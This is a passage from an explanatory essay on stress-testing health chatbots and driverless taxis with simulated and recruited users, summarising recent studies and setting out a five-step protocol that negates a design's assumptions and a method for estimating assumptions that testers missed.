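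Jain and Sandhu used the same language model to write most of the grading criteria and to apply them, and one author checked only a sample. They also measured the simulator's obedience rather than its realism, and they warn that even an obedient simulator may underrepresent dialects and accessibility needs.

These faults matter more when developers use simulators for training. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small language model with different simulators, then had 283 people compare the results on writing tasks. The copy trained with a role-playing model won 51 percent of comparisons with the untrained original, no measurable gain. A copy trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58 percent against the original and 57 percent against the role-play copy.

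Automatic judges gave the role-play copy 88.5 out of 100 when it talked to the simulator it had trained with, but 72.9 with the one based on real messages. The other copy scored 88.7 with the role-play simulator and 82.5 with the one based on real messages. A good score with a familiar simulator can therefore mean that the assistant has adapted to that simulator's quirks. A larger role-play model produced no significant improvement, but a larger simulator based on real messages did. The experiment used small assistants, and larger ones might adapt differently.

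### Making simulated users harder to help

In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) built simulated customers who ask for services the agent can't provide, wander off the subject, lose patience or send incomplete messages. A second program tracks which facts the customer has given and makes sure the agent eventually receives all of them. This keeps the task solvable, so a failure is evidence of a weakness in the agent.

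Wandering off the subject lowered the success rate most, by 29.1 percent relative to cooperative users, averaged over five agents and two tests. On booking tasks, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate fell only from 92.7 to 89.3 percent, while that of the smaller open model Qwen3-30B fell from 48.3 to 27.2 percent.

A small model trained only with cooperative customers averaged 78.8 percent success across all five types of user. Adding uncooperative customers to its training raised the average to 86.9 percent, and its success with impossible requests rose from 61.2 to 85.7 percent. But the researchers measured these gains with the kind of simulator they had used for training. Given Suh and colleagues' result, a company would need to repeat the test with people before expecting the same improvement in service.

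Tests with distressed users need to be longer, because a chatbot can start well and then change its advice. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) takes 30 simulated people through controlled changes in distress, with and without a delusional belief, to separate the effects of distress and delusion. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) combines five psychiatric vulnerabilities with six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky decision, to create 30 simulated users, and tests nine chatbots with them. In *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a simulated user has a crisis after 30 sessions and later insists that she is well. The 60-session test checks whether the chatbot accepts this claim without evidence.

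*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) uses 20-turn conversations because most of its pilot conversations had settled into a pattern by about turn 15. Real people might behave differently, and 20 turns is too short to detect rare failures that become likely only over hundreds of exchanges. A chatbot could also receive the study's "green" rating without giving adequate support, because the rating means only that the study found no harmful behavior.

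Language models usually write the distressed users' messages too, and *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* cautions that its simulated users are not calibrated to real patients. For *DistressBench* (2026), clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the prompts instead. They know how people in crisis talk, but mostly from those who sought help. The test also assumes US crisis services, so a good score is weak evidence of safety elsewhere.

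Long tests can lead to improvements. After Mittal and colleagues changed the Kenyan chatbot, it maintained its emergency advice in every scenario where the user played down symptoms. In one, it kept giving this advice through six successive excuses for not going to the hospital. The South African chatbot improved less. In the case of a child who might have had meningitis, it no longer agreed that the family could wait until morning, but it never recommended anything more urgent than going to a clinic or pharmacy "soon".

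### Recruiting people the design may have missed

Personas include only the differences their author knows to include. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their personas fall far short of lived experience and can be stereotypical. Recruiting people from the groups that a design may fail is a more direct test. Seshadri and colleagues did this and found a gap between dialects that the average result from simulation had hidden.

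Recruiting at random is inefficient for this purpose. If a design fails a share p of the people who might take part, the chance that n randomly chosen testers include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a driverless taxi service fails a third of wheelchair users, and wheelchair users are 1 percent of the public (both invented figures). A random panel of 100 people would have a 28 percent chance of including someone the service fails, while a panel of six wheelchair users would have a 91 percent chance.

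Wheelchair users can demonstrate how they move on a closed course, and engineers can give those movements to a simulated pedestrian, so nobody has to move in front of a test car. This should produce better data than Liu and colleagues got from graduate students pretending to use mobility aids. Similarly, people who have recovered from a mental health crisis could review simulated chatbot conversations, so that people in crisis don't have to test the chatbot themselves.

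These participants should also help decide what to test. For example, a man who sometimes pushes his wheelchair backward with his feet can tell the testers this before they write any scenarios.

### A worked protocol

A team can combine these methods in five steps.

1. List the behaviors that the design relies on. Hazard analysis and the structural questions that Harel and colleagues suggest can supply many of them.
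2. Negate each one.
3. Build the mildest realistic case in which the negation is true.
4. Run it, repeatedly if the results vary.
5. Record whether the system noticed, as well as whether anyone would have been harmed.

If a red team starts with mildly unusual behavior, a failure is hard to dismiss. Andrew Ng could dismiss a system's failure to handle a pedestrian on a pogo stick, but not its failure to handle a person crossing slowly in good light. If the system passes, the team can make the case harder one detail at a time until the system fails, then judge how common that situation is.

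The table applies the protocol to a driverless taxi and a health chatbot.

| Step | Driverless taxi | Health chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior relied on | People move in the direction they face | A user who says "thanks" has finished |
| Negation | Someone moves backward | A user says "thanks" but still needs help |
| Mildest realistic case | A man pushes his wheelchair slowly backward over a marked crosswalk in daylight | A new mother reports high blood pressure, gets urgent advice, says "thanks" and then asks whether tomorrow is soon enough |
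| Run | In simulation, then with a dummy on a closed track | On the complete service, including the software that ends conversations |
| Record | When the forecast first shows him crossing, and when the car slows | Whether the safety concern stays open, and what receives her second message |

Testers should record whether the system caused harm separately from whether it detected the unexpected behavior. In the taxi example, the car might wrongly predict that the man will return to the curb but still stop, because it stops for anyone near a crosswalk. A tester who recorded only "no collision" would miss the wrong prediction. The next test should move the man away from the crosswalk and change nothing else, so that the car has to rely on its prediction.

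In tests of the Kenyan service, Mittal and colleagues found two failures in the software around the chatbot. After the chatbot raised a concern about high blood pressure in a woman who had recently given birth, the software ended the session at her next polite reply. In another test, the service alerted a clinician and returned the user to the main menu, so her next message, about voices telling her to harm her baby, went to the menu instead of to the chatbot or a person. The team had to stop the software from closing a conversation while a serious concern was open, and send urgent cases to human operators, because changing the chatbot's instructions would not have fixed either problem.

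The transcript alone may not show whether the chatbot or the surrounding software caused such a failure, so testers need the internal records too. They also need many runs, because after 30 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be almost 10 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 runs without a failure.

Teams should keep some cases unchanged between versions. Mittal and colleagues added harder scenarios as they went, which helped them find new faults but made their scores hard to compare between rounds.

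### What if the testers share the designers' assumptions?

The protocol can't negate an assumption that nobody lists. Deng and colleagues asked 11 professionals who evaluate or red-team AI to write personas, and 10 of them wrote about themselves. Writing about oneself makes a persona easier to imagine, but a team of young software engineers would mostly produce personas of young software engineers. Using language models to play the users doesn't remove the problem. Mittal and colleagues used the same model to play the users and judge the conversations, so a blind spot in that model could affect both tasks.

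Having a second team make its own list helps, and comparing the two lists gives a rough estimate of what both have missed. If one team finds a assumptions, the other finds b, and c are on both lists, the estimated total is

a · b / c

If one team lists 20 assumptions, another lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 30 (20 × 15 ÷ 10). The teams have found 25 between them, so about five are missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The method assumes that the two searches are independent. Teams with similar backgrounds will tend to find and overlook the same assumptions, which makes the overlap large and the estimate too low. The second list should therefore come from people with different experience, such as test-car operators, complaint handlers and disabled users.

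After launch, the team can keep checking its list of assumptions against complaints and near misses. For each one, someone should look up whether the list included the assumption that failed. If it often didn't, the team needs new people to write the list more than it needs new tests.
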